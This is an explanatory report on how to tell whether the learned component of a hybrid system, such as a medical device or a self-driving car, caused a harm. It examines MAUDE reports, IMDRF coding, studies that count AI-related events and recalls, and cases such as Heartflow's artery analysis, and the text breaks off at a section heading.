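# Deciding whether a machine learning component caused a harm: evidence from medical device, vehicle and AI incident records

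## What does it mean to say that the learned part caused the harm?

In machine learning, engineers make software by supplying examples instead of rules. To build a program that finds the arteries in a heart scan, they gather scans on which specialists have traced the arteries, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its tracings come close to the specialists'. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is usually hard to work out afterwards. The part of a product made this way is its *learned component*.

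People rarely use a learned component on its own. A car that steers itself on the motorway also has cameras, brakes, a lot of hand-written code and a person in the driving seat. A mammography machine may have image software trained on examples, but it also has an X-ray tube and a motor that swings the tube around the patient. Such a product is a *hybrid system*, which combines a learned component with other software, hardware and the people who operate it.

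When a hybrid system hurts someone, the event may end up in a public record. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Companies must report certain crashes of vehicles with driving automation under a Standing General Order from the road safety regulator. The AI Incident Database gathers alleged harms, mostly from the news. Readers go to these records to learn how dangerous AI is, but they mostly find that a product with AI in it was in use when something went wrong. Drawing a conclusion about the learned component from that takes more steps than one might expect.

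### Three claims of rising strength

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguished between a patient dying while using a device, dying because of the device, and dying because of the device's AI.

The same distinction applies to any harm and any hybrid system. *Involvement* is the claim that the system was in use when the harm happened. *System causation* is the claim that the product as a whole caused the harm or contributed to it. *Component causation* is the claim that the learned component in particular did. Establishing component causation also establishes the other two claims, but evidence of involvement alone is not evidence of either kind of causation.

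Some reports in MAUDE support only the weaker claims. In November 2018 a woman told the maker of a blood glucose meter that her husband, who used the meter, had died. The death turned out to be unrelated to the meter. The database still lists the report as a death, although the FDA reserves that category for deaths that the reporter thinks the device caused or may have caused. This case shows only involvement. In other reports, the arm of a mammography machine moved without a command and struck the patient. These are clear cases of system causation, but the arm's movement gives no reason to suspect the learned image-processing software.

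### The but-for test

In law and in ordinary reasoning, a factor usually counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the movement of the mammography arm was a cause of the injury, because the patient would not have been struck if the arm had stayed still. The image software was not a cause, because the arm would still have swung if a different program had been used.

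"Without it" must be specified more fully for a learned component than for a motor. It could mean the same product with a correct output, the same product with the learned component removed, or a doctor working alone. Suppose a network misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed. A correct output would have saved the patient, but removing the network would not have, so the network is a but-for cause only under the first comparison. Blaming "the algorithm" without stating the comparison therefore leaves the main question unanswered.

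There are also two standard difficulties, which have nothing special to do with AI. One arises when several faults were each necessary. A MAUDE report describes somebody planning radiotherapy from home during the pandemic, apparently on a laptop with a small screen, who clicked on the wrong function and moved the target area. The plan then went through review and approval, where nobody noticed, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. Write A for the stray click, B for the failed review and H for the misdirected treatment:

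H = A and B

Removing either fault would have prevented the harm, so both pass the but-for test, and the test does not rank them. Whoever fills in a "root cause" has to choose on other grounds, such as which fault was more unusual or would be cheaper to fix. This situation is close to normal in hybrid systems, because designers often put a human check after an automated step, and an automated error that reaches a patient has then usually been missed by a person too. It is therefore easier than it sounds to establish that a learned component caused a harm, but the finding is also less damning, because the component can be a but-for cause alongside four or five others. Formal methods exist for dividing blame among joint causes, but a finding that the component was a cause does not establish its share.

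The opposite difficulty arises when two faults would each have been enough. Imagine a program that sets insulin doses. Its glucose sensor reads too high, by enough to push the dose past the dangerous level. Its learned component also overshoots, by enough to do the same on a perfectly good reading. Now the structure is

H = A or B

If a bad sensor and a faulty learned component are each enough to cause an overdose, correcting only one of them does not prevent it. Neither fault passes the but-for test, so the test would imply that neither caused the overdose. Lawyers and philosophers address this by counting a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. By that standard, both faults are causes. But the standard only helps an investigator who knows about both. Someone who finds the bad sensor has a complete explanation and little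 reason to keep looking, while someone who replays the case with a corrected learned component and sees the same overdose may wrongly clear the component.

A cause need not be a fault, either. One user of an over-the-counter heart monitor was having a heart attack when the device returned "normal sinus rhythm", and put off seeking care because of it. The device detects irregular rhythms, not heart attacks, and its maker pointed out that a heart can keep a normal rhythm during a heart attack. So the output may well have been correct, but if the user's account is right, it was still a but-for cause of the delay. The maker attributed such events to use error, which is a judgement about who should have known better and does not settle whether the output caused the delay.

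### Why a wrong prediction need not be a malfunction

It is harder to establish a fault in a learned component than in a motor, because many learned components produce probabilities. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a certain disease at 80%, when the patient turns out to be healthy. This one case cannot show whether the device malfunctioned, because one in five patients given that estimate would be healthy even if the device worked perfectly.

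Errors in the device's probabilities can be detected across a group of patients. Suppose the device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and 30 of them have it. If the predictions were sound, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about eight in either direction. Thirty is far outside that range, so the device is *miscalibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities do not match how often the predicted outcome occurs. A device can also be well calibrated across all patients but badly calibrated for older patients or for one ethnic group, and detecting that takes even more cases. But a MAUDE report covers a single event, so, as Babic and colleagues argue, it has no natural place for a fault that exists only in the relation between many predictions and many outcomes.

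Even proof that the device was miscalibrated would not establish who was harmed. The but-for test also depends on what each patient's doctor would have done with a better number. Suppose a calibrated device would have given all 100 patients 30%. The effect of the same fault in the learned component then depends on the clinic's threshold for ordering a biopsy. If the threshold is 20%, every patient would have had the biopsy anyway, and the fault made no difference. If the threshold is 50%, 70 healthy people had a biopsy they would otherwise have avoided, and 30 ill people had one they needed and would otherwise have missed.

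### A heart scan with a network, a physics model and an analyst

The Heartflow analysis, a commercial product, illustrates most of these problems. It helps doctors judge whether a narrowed coronary artery is depriving the heart muscle of blood. The established test is to thread a wire into the artery and measure the pressure on both sides of the narrowing. The pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it is the *fractional flow reserve*, and doctors treat a value of 0.80 or less as a sign that the blood supply is restricted. The Heartflow analysis estimates this ratio from a CT scan instead. Heartflow, the maker, describes the result as a calculation from simulated pressure, velocity and blood flow in a 3D computer model of the arteries.

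The hospital uploads the scan to the company. A neural network, which is the learned component, extracts the anatomy of the arteries from the images, and a physics model then computes how blood would flow through them. People also take part in the analysis. A committee at NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, worried about their involvement, and King's College London's *HeartFlow Technical Evaluation*, completed in May 2015, examined it. Most of the analysis was automatic, but a case analyst could edit any part of it by hand, and the edits could change the flow estimate.

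Which parts of HeartFlow's product are learned seems to depend on the version. Innolitics' *HEARTFLOW FFRCT*, a third-party summary of the product's original US authorisation, describes analysts generating the 3D model and fluid-dynamics software simulating the flow. The FDA (2025) cleared a newer version in July 2025, and Innolitics' *HeartFlow Analysis* lists deep learning for both steps in that version. If both summaries are right, a wrong flow simulation would be a physics error in the original version but might be a learned one in the newer version, so a claim that the learned part caused a harm needs to specify the version.

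Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose analysis on 18 January 2019 came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result was a false negative, meaning it had cleared a patient who did have the disease. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation. The maker filed a report under "injury", but its own investigation then traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake and not to the software.

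The other account, also from MAUDE, describes a patient with an acute heart attack involving two arteries. The analysis gave values of 0.83 and 0.92, both on the safe side of the cutoff. A second analysis gave one value below 0.50 and another of 0.74. The patient had an emergency procedure to reopen the arteries. Researchers who classified this report counted it as an algorithm error.

These could be two verdicts on one event, but without a shared report number, nobody should treat them as the same case. Both accounts involve a false negative that came to light later and an urgent trip to the catheter laboratory. But the account of the 2019 case gives no flow values, while the other gives flow values but no date and mentions no analyst. NICE's *Review of MTG32* (2021) counted 91 MAUDE records of false negatives from this product between April 2016 and February 2020, so the similarities could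 be coincidental.

In the second account, the reading of 0.83 could have been wrong even if the software was working normally. In a Japanese study of 139 vessels that NICE reviewed, about 7% of estimates between 0.81 and 0.90 fell on the wrong side of the cutoff. The change to below 0.50 is harder to explain as ordinary error. When analysts process the same scan twice, the results normally differ by less than 0.1, according to evidence that King's College London reviewed, though most of it came from arteries with healthy values. So if both analyses used the same scan, something in the processing probably changed between them, possibly the network's tracing, an analyst's edit or a setting in the physics model. The researchers used "algorithm error" to mean a wrong result from processing data, which covers both the network and the physics model, so the term applies to the system as a whole.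 Nobody had evaluated the product in patients who had had a heart attack within the previous month. If this patient's attack came shortly before the scan, the decision to order the analysis is also a candidate cause.

In the 2019 case, "an analyst's mistake" could describe two different events. The analyst may have spoiled a correct tracing, in which case the network was not at fault. Or the network may have traced the artery wrongly and the analyst failed to fix it. The case would then have the same form as the radiotherapy plan, with two necessary faults, one of them in the learned component. Babic and colleagues do not describe the mistake, but they argue that "injury" was the wrong label because the device was not the cause. That follows only if the device is just the software. But the analyst worked on the scan before any result reached the hospital, and the hospital had bought the finished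 analysis. If the analyst's work counts as part of the device, system causation holds, but component causation remains unproved.

### Where the chain can break

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, trace a failure in healthcare AI forwards through five stages, whereas the discussion so far has worked backwards from a harm. A weakness upstream, such as poor training data or a change in the patients, affects the AI's behaviour, for instance by causing a missed diagnosis. People then accept, question or ignore the output, and their response changes a decision about tests, treatment or referral. The final stage is harm to a person. Sebin and Karaman Sebin place a check at each stage and allow that real events can branch or skip stages. They also stress that a correct output can end in harm, for example by sending a clinic more referrals than it can handle.

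The best illustration comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to advise clinicians. Reviewers looked at 1,469 patient visits and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them. Sixty-seven of those recommendations made it into the final record of the visit. A count of model failures would therefore be 115, and a count of failures that got past the clinicians would be 67, but neither is a count of injured patients. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and its investigators judged no serious adverse events to be related to the AI.

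## How does a medical device report record a cause?

Manufacturers write most of the MAUDE reports on AI devices. They often have to file before anyone knows why the harm happened. If a report later names a cause, the finding usually comes from the manufacturer's own investigation.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) maintains the codes that go into these reports. Its guide to using them (IMDRF, 2026) includes a teaching case about an AI program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and flags suspected cases so that doctors review them sooner. The program fails to flag a 73-year-old patient who has pneumonia and a chronic lung disease. The patient is diagnosed late and is admitted to intensive care.

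### When a report is due

If this happened in the United States, the federal regulation on device reports, 21 CFR Part 803, would apply. It places reporting duties on manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals and nursing homes. Patients, relatives and clinicians can also report, but don't have to.

A report is due when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if nobody has proved that it did. The intensive care stay would probably meet this test as soon as the company learned that its program had missed the pneumonia.

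As Babic and colleagues summarise the regulation, "contributed to" covers design, manufacture, labelling and user error as well as malfunctions. A report can therefore be due even when the device worked as its designers intended. Heartflow may have been following this rule when it reported a false negative that it traced to an analyst's mistake. Babic and colleagues treat that report as over-reporting because the software had not malfunctioned, but the regulation does not exempt human mistakes.

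Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. MAUDE has two malfunction reports on the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets hospital staff watch patients' heart monitors remotely. In both, the platform failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. No patient was seriously harmed, but one easily could be if the failure happened again. A count of reports therefore includes harms that somebody thought likely as well as harms that happened.

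A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report. The limit drops to five days mainly when the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. For many devices, manufacturers may instead group some malfunctions into summary reports. Thirty days is a short time to work out why a neural network missed a shadow on an X-ray, so the manufacturer may file the initial report without a cause and can add its findings in a follow-up.

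### What the entry contains

The public entry gives the event type (death, injury or malfunction). It has fields for the event's date and place and the reporter's occupation, followed by codes and free text. One part of the text describes the event, and another gives the manufacturer's account.

Many of the fields are empty. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices and compared them with device reports in general:

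| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing locations are a particular problem for learned components, which can work well in one hospital and badly in another whose patients differ from those in the training data. Without locations, nobody can check whether failures cluster in certain places. Manufacturers cannot always get missing information later. In one report from DarioHealth, which makes a consumer blood glucose monitor, the user had refused to troubleshoot with the company. In another case, a user never replied to its messages.

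Almost every report has an event type, but the type can be wrong. Only two of the 943 reports had the type "death", and both were about DarioHealth's monitor. One was the November 2018 report of a husband's death that turned out to be unrelated to the meter. In the other, from February 2019, a man told the company that his spouse, who used the monitor, had died. The report mentioned many health complications and no indication that the device was involved. This does not rule out the device, since a false reading can lead to a wrong insulin dose without the family knowing. Still, neither report gives any reason to blame the monitor, and without these two the sample would contain no deaths.

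The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has a code, "death not related to reported adverse event", that lets a manufacturer record a death without linking it to the incident. Readers who look only at the event type will miss it.

### Seven groups of codes

The FDA has matched each of its own codes to a single code from the forum, and manufacturers can use either. The codes come in seven groups, and IMDRF expects every report to have at least one code from each. For the missed pneumonia, it recommends these:

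| Group | What the codes describe | Codes for the missed pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| A | Problem observed with the device | False negative result |
| G | Component involved | Computer software |
| E | Patient's signs and symptoms | Pneumonia |
| F | Effect on the patient's health | Misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis, delayed treatment, disease progression, worsening of an existing condition |
| B | Type of investigation | Review of event logs, analysis of information from the user |
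| C | Findings of the investigation | AI training or validation problem |
| D | Root cause | AI training or validation process |

The A codes describe what people observed, and IMDRF wants them to be factual, not speculative. Causes belong in groups C and D, which IMDRF treats as part of the manufacturer's investigation. Two of these codes, C1010 and D19, cover a fault in training or validation, but the form doesn't require a yes-or-no answer on whether a learned component was at fault. A manufacturer that chooses D19 is claiming that the learned component in its own product caused the problem.

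In the teaching case, that claim rests on two findings that fit together well. The training data contained too few elderly patients with other illnesses, and the program mistook certain shadows, common in people with this lung disease, for normal variation. But the company identified the problem only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. If earlier versions would have caught this pneumonia, the update is also a but-for cause. The recommended codes don't cover the update or what the hospital did with X-rays that the program had not flagged, although the length of the delay presumably depended on how the hospital handled them.

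The two AI codes also don't cover harm from errors that a model is expected to make. Suppose a well-trained network detects 95% of pneumonias, as its manufacturer promised, but misses one patient's. The miss may be a but-for cause of harm to the patient, yet an investigation may find nothing wrong with the training or validation. The manufacturer might then reasonably choose "cause not established".

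Older reports may lack the AI codes simply because the codes did not exist yet. According to an archived FDA list of updates, D18 was new in March 2021. D19 is therefore probably newer still, and if so, it was not available for many of the reports that researchers have studied.

A manufacturer can enter several cause codes, although the phrase "root cause" suggests only one. IMDRF gives the example of a heart catheter that failed because of both its design and a broken component, and recommends a code for each. The codes do not show how much each cause contributed, though IMDRF generally advises putting the most relevant one first.

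A report can also be complete but contain almost no information, because every group has a code for "insufficient information" or "not yet determined". IMDRF notes that a manufacturer can code a report fully and correctly knowing only the name of the device. These codes let readers tell an unknown cause from a forgotten field.

### Software, usage and missing information

A11, the problem code for computer software, does not separate AI failures from other software failures. An older FDA definition refers to "written programs, codes, and/or software system" and does not mention AI. It survives in *Computer Software Problem*, an entry in the French medical catalogue CISMeF. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the category as covering written programs or AI systems. Under either wording, a typing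 error in hand-written code and a badly trained network can receive the same code.

A search for A11 would also miss the pneumonia case. IMDRF recommends coding that case as "false negative result", which belongs to A09, the group for wrong output. A09 is no better as a marker of AI, because a blood test with a bad chemical can also produce a false negative.

A separate code, A23, covers problems with how people used a device, and A26 covers reports with too little information to identify the problem. Ren and colleagues looked for all these codes in MAUDE reports and European safety notices on 903 AI devices. They found A11 for 38 devices, A23 for 31, A09 for 26 and A26 for 18. A device can have several codes, and none of these codes separates the learned component from the rest of the product.

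The component codes could in principle distinguish a machine learning component from other software. The FDA's *eMDR System Enhancements* records that the agency added a field for these codes to its reporting form. But in IMDRF's own AI example, the component code is just "computer software". If a manufacturer coded a wrong Heartflow result the same way, the neural network that traces the arteries and the physics model that simulates blood flow would get the same code.

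### The heart monitors that read "normal"

Because manufacturers investigate their own products, they decide how to classify a failure. MAUDE contains five reports of people whose consumer heart monitor showed "normal sinus rhythm" while they were having a heart attack. The manufacturer attributed all five to use error and replied that the device was labelled as not intended to detect heart attacks.

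The five cases differ in whether the user delayed seeking care, which the term "use error" does not show. In the case already described, the user delayed because of the reading. Two other users did not delay, and one of the remaining reports says the user may have. One user took a reading two minutes before calling an ambulance, was told that everything was fine, and called anyway. For users who did not delay, the reading did not change when they got help, so their reports show only that the device was involved.

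IMDRF's guide partly supports the manufacturer. In one example, a patient with an artificial hip falls while playing an intensive sport, and the stem of the implant breaks. The instructions had warned against sport, so the recommended root cause is "failure to follow instructions". But the guide does not record every lapse by a user as the cause. In another example, a powered wheelchair rolls into a junction without a command, and a technician finds that its owner had skipped the scheduled brake maintenance. The guide leaves the cause as "not established" because the maintenance was not directly related to the movement.

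The heart monitor cases resemble the hip case more than the wheelchair case, since the users did rely on the device for something the labelling excluded. But the regulation counts labelling and design among the possible contributing factors, and several users had taken "normal sinus rhythm" to mean that nothing was wrong. Arguably, a warning in the labelling is not enough when the screen shows "normal" to somebody with chest pain. Other manufacturers have described use errors differently. For example, after users made mistakes with a radiotherapy planning program, its manufacturer reported that the program worked as designed, but that the company would consider making it easier to use.

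Some manufacturers record "use error" and also deny that the device contributed to the event. In one MAUDE report, the manufacturer blamed the user and wrote that the device "did not cause or contribute to" the event. Under the regulation, however, user error is one of the ways a device can contribute to an event. A reader who takes the manufacturer's statement at face value would conclude that the device played no part, when the manufacturer may have meant only that nothing in it was broken.

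### Finding the devices that use machine learning

MAUDE has no label for AI. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), who advise device companies, list its searchable fields, and none is for AI. Anyone studying harm from learned components must therefore start with a list of devices and then look for reports on each one.

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, which had 950 entries in August 2024. The agency compiled it from public documents and outside sources, not from information collected while reviewing the devices, so it can miss products whose documents don't mention machine learning. It may also include products that don't belong there. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, could not tell what the FDA counts as "AI-enabled", and after reading the documents for some of the devices, they doubted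 that the label was right. In many countries manufacturers themselves declare whether a device uses AI, and saying that it does can help them market it.

Researchers who searched approval documents and marketing material for signs of machine learning found many blood glucose meters that did not seem to use it. Such a meter only measures glucose, though its readings may go to a separate program that does use machine learning. Babic and colleagues counted DarioHealth's monitor as an AI device, and it accounts for 275 of their 943 reports. If it is one of the meters without a learned component, more than a quarter of the sample, including both "deaths", is not evidence about learned components.

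### Other countries' databases

Researchers cannot easily avoid these problems by using another country's records. Ong and colleagues reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025 and found that most did not mark which devices use AI. The main international systems for naming devices have no AI terms, so researchers often have no term to search for.

In several countries, the public cannot see the reports. India keeps its reports private, and Singapore shows them only to manufacturers and health professionals. China's database is also closed, and its regulator had published annual summaries only up to 2020. New Zealand has a public database of recalls but none of adverse events. The United Kingdom publishes alerts and safety notices, but the options for searching them are limited. The European Union was still planning the part of its shared database that will hold incident reports,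 and until it opens, each member country keeps its own records.

Australia and Canada have public databases of adverse events, and Australia's is searchable by type of device. But Ong and colleagues found that the amount of detail varied between reports and between countries. Their language-processing software did not sort the reports accurately enough, so they had to read samples by hand. MAUDE has gaps, but it is one of the better sources.

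### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single database for all the products it regulates, and announced that the system would replace MAUDE in May. By June it had become the main public source of device reports, according to Chen (2026), who writes for device manufacturers. The FDA promised to publish reports in real time, whereas the old systems were updated quarterly.

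This makes the reports easier to access but does not make them better evidence of cause. At the launch, the FDA acknowledged that the reports "have limitations" and said they are used to spot patterns or clusters that might point to unknown risks. The new system also carries a warning that the data may be inaccurate and may include unverified claims, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note to device companies from the law firm Morgan Lewis. A cluster of missed pneumonias would be a good reason to investigate a program, but investigators would still have to find out why they were missed.

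Morgan Lewis adds that the launch did not change what companies have to report, although the FDA announced in May that it would no longer support some of the codes. The forum's codes changed only a little. The release notes (IMDRF, 2026) list 43 reworded problem codes, including A11, and no new ones. IMDRF also added two codes for investigation findings. One of them, "device problem excluded", lets a manufacturer record that its investigation ruled out a problem with the device. IMDRF's guide gives the example of a patient who died after a defibrillator correctly found no rhythm it could treat with a shock. A manufacturer could perhaps use the same code for a heart monitor that correctly displayed "normal sinus rhythm" during a heart attack, even if the reading had led the user to stay at home.

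Bigger changes may come from outside the reporting form. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after they go on the market. In November, the non-profit ECRI announced that it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

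## How often do device reports point to the learned part?

MAUDE has no field for whether a learned component was at fault, so researchers have to judge this from the report text. The learned part is suspected in 8%, 9% or 25% of reports on AI devices, depending on the count, and the 25% could be as high as 60%. The counts differ mainly because the researchers started from different devices and looked for different things.

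### One cause per report

The 9% figure comes from an analysis published in 2023. The researchers listed 508 devices that earlier publications had described as using AI or machine learning, and searched MAUDE for reports on them from January 2015 to October 2021. They checked the approval documents and marketing material for each device that had a report, and excluded devices for which they found no sign of machine learning. That left 266 reports on 25 devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports.

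Two researchers classified every report independently, then agreed on a verdict or called in a third researcher if they could not. They assigned each report one cause, either the root cause the reporter had named or the most significant factor leading up to the event.

By that rule, 218 of the 266 reports (82%) concerned the data going into the device. In 203 of those, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical or electrical trouble such as a scanner arm moving without a command, a broken part or a scan that stopped halfway. In the other 15, it captured bad data, such as an image with artefacts or a missing edge. Another 18 reports (7%) involved mistakes in using the device. Only 25 (9%) described "algorithm errors", including insulin doses that were higher than expected, wrong bladder volumes and a contraceptive app that mispredicted ovulation.

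Even these 25 are not all failures of learned components, because the term also covers hand-written algorithms. The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell from the reports where in the chain of algorithms a problem arose.

The category can also miss learned faults. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA regulates 399 of the 1,614 entries on its AI list (25%) as ultrasound, CT, X-ray or other imaging systems. The AI in these machines typically helps reconstruct the image, reduce noise or position the scanner. If a learned reconstruction step puts an artefact into a scan, a researcher reading the report could easily classify the problem as bad input data.

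### One machine with 184 reports

One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports, or 69%. It contains learned software, but it is also a large machine with moving parts, and most of the reports about it concern the machinery.

Excluding this machine's reports leaves 82. If none of the 25 algorithm errors came from the machine, their share rises from 9% to 30%. Some may have, since the researchers mention image enhancement problems without naming the device. If five did, the share would be 24%. The 9% figure therefore depends heavily on this machine, but data acquisition would still be the largest category without it, with at least 34 of the 82 reports.

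The sample also contains only two reports on Heartflow's type of product, although NICE counted 91 false negatives in MAUDE, all within the period the researchers searched. Part of the gap may be deliberate, because the researchers counted only events after a listed device's approval, and early versions of the product may not have qualified as machine learning. They also searched partly by product name, and names in MAUDE vary.

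If the other 89 false negatives belonged in the sample and were all algorithm errors, the share would be 114 of 355 reports, or 32%. That assumption is generous, because Heartflow blamed at least one false negative on an analyst. Leaving out the mammography machine as well would raise the share to 114 of 171, or 67%. The share therefore ranges from one report in eleven to two in three, depending on how two products are counted.

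A different decision about the device list could have lowered the share of algorithm errors just as much. The search returned more than a thousand results for each of five devices, including 11,848 for one. The researchers excluded all five because they could not confirm that any used machine learning. If they had trusted the published lists, those results would have far outnumbered the 25 algorithm errors.

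### "Potentially related" to AI

In a 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, 108 of 429 reports (25.2%) described a problem potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to decide.

This standard is easier to meet than the one in the 2023 analysis, because a problem can be potentially related to AI even if AI wasn't the main cause, or a cause at all. If a monitor gives a wrong reading and nobody knows why, a reader can reasonably call the event potentially AI-related, even if the same reader might choose a dirty sensor when required to name one cause.

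The upper limit is so high because of the undecided reports. If all 148 involved AI, the total would be 256 of 429, or 60%. Leaving them out gives 108 of 281, or 38%, but that assumes the undecided reports resemble the others. They may differ because a broken motor is easy to recognise as something other than AI, even from a short description. The reports that the readers could not classify may therefore contain a disproportionate share of unexplained wrong results.

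The 2023 analysis had no "undecided" group, so it assigned a cause to every report, however little the person who wrote the report knew. This makes the results look more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Larger counts with less reading

Babic and colleagues had 943 reports, but they did not calculate how many pointed to the learned part. They read selected reports and found that many events coded as algorithm malfunctions were mistakes by technicians or analysts.

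They also found that the reports came from very few products. They say fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. But in their own table, the four largest product types account for only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Still, DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor and a bioMérieux laboratory machine together account for 63%. The bioMérieux machine, with 319 reports, identifies microbes by comparing a sample's measurements with stored profiles of known species.

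Most of the reports on the laboratory machine describe a misidentified microbe, and many of these errors appear to stem from gaps in the stored profiles. It is debatable whether such a gap is a fault in the learned part, because a missing species resembles both a gap in training data and a missing entry in an ordinary reference book. If these reports count as learned faults, they alone could bring the share in this sample to about a third.

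Babic and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank products by how dangerous they are. Nobody knows how often hospitals and patients used each device, so the report counts have no *denominator*, the amount of use needed to turn a count into a rate. A manufacturer may also have many reports because it is unusually diligent about filing them.

Another group of researchers linked MAUDE to 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. They found 489 events involving 36 of the devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. They did not sort the events by cause. Their total is about half of what Babic and colleagues found, although both groups took their devices from the FDA's list. The matching method may explain the difference, because this group searched by authorisation number, and few reports in the 2023 analysis were linked to one.

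Reuters published the most recent count in an investigation that Tuoi Tre News republished as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). It found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

That figure depends on how the people filing the reports described the problems. One person reported that the "ai algorithm is faulty" in Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, and that it attached the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. That report clearly belongs among the 115. A report that a heart monitor missed an irregular rhythm might not be counted, even if the learned component caused the miss. The count could also include crashes in hand-written code, since those are software problems too.

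| Reports | What the readers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266 | Algorithm error as the single cause | 25 | 9% |
| 266, minus one mammography machine | Algorithm error as the single cause | up to 25 of 82 | up to 30% |
| 429 | Potentially related to AI | 108 | 25% |
| 429 | Potentially related to AI, or undecided | 256 | 60% |
| 1,401 | Mentions a problem with software, algorithms or programming | 115 | 8% |

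The two studies' figures of 8% and 9% are probably close by coincidence, because one depends on a researcher's choice of a main cause and the other on a reporter's choice of words. Both samples also include a lot of hardware, which lowers both figures. None of the rows gives the share of reports in which the learned component was a but-for cause, because nobody had the evidence to apply that test.

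### Can a reporter see a bad inference?

The 2023 analysis concluded that safety problems with these devices involve much more than algorithms, and that safety work should cover the whole system, including the scanner and the user. The need to cover the whole system is hard to dispute, since scanner arms struck patients. Most of the problems described in the reports do lie outside the algorithm, but algorithms may play a larger part in the harm than they do in the reports.

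When a program misses a tumour, the error is unlikely to reach MAUDE, because the result looks the same as a healthy patient's. The error comes to light only if the patient falls ill, somebody goes back to the old scan, and that person suspects the software and not the radiologist. By contrast, a radiographer who sees a scanner arm jam knows at once that something is wrong and which machine is at fault.

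There is evidence that clinicians overlook errors made by an AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised experiment in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses with an AI's help. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when the AI was systematically biased, and showing them image-based explanations of its output did not significantly reduce the drop. Clinicians who accept a wrong answer have no reason to report it.

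Researchers who check many predictions against what happened to the patients do find faults. One hospital program predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score only 63% of the time, although its manufacturer had claimed up to 83%. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over the years. Neither problem would show in a single patient's record, so neither is likely to lead to a device report.

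A suspected bad inference may not be real. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use deep learning, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one event. It blamed some of the others on the way data was displayed, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. The company declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 16 events the device missed.

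### What recalls add

Recalls offer a partial check, because a manufacturer normally has to investigate the cause of a defect before correcting it. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared 162 recalls of AI devices with 43,100 recalls of other devices that the FDA had cleared by the same route. Software was the root cause of 75 of the AI recalls (46%), compared with 9% of the others. Use error was the root cause of two AI recalls.

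The researchers who counted 489 events also attributed 85 of 113 recalls (75%) to software. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a third study, of 182 recalls involving 60 devices, in which the most common problem was a diagnostic or measurement error. That category doesn't identify the cause, so it could include errors from bad software as well as from a bad sensor.

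Software therefore looks far more important in recalls than in event reports. This is partly because the two kinds of record count different things. If a motor fails in 50 hospitals, MAUDE may receive 50 reports, but the manufacturer may need only one recall to fix it. Recalls also favour defects that a company can correct, so we would expect a low number for use error even if users often made mistakes.

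"Software" again includes hand-written code as well as the learned part. The 113 recalls include software that could bring up a different patient when comparing scans, a device that was slow to start and another that logged the same glucose reading twice, all familiar programming faults. A recall for low sensitivity that delayed diagnoses sounds more like a bad inference, but such descriptions are rare in the list. Chen and colleagues' comparison has no root-cause category for training data or a trained model, and manufacturers were still investigating 37 of the 162 AI recalls. The recalls therefore weaken the claim that software is a minor source of problems, but they don't show that machine learning causes many of them.

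### Are mistakes in use more dangerous?

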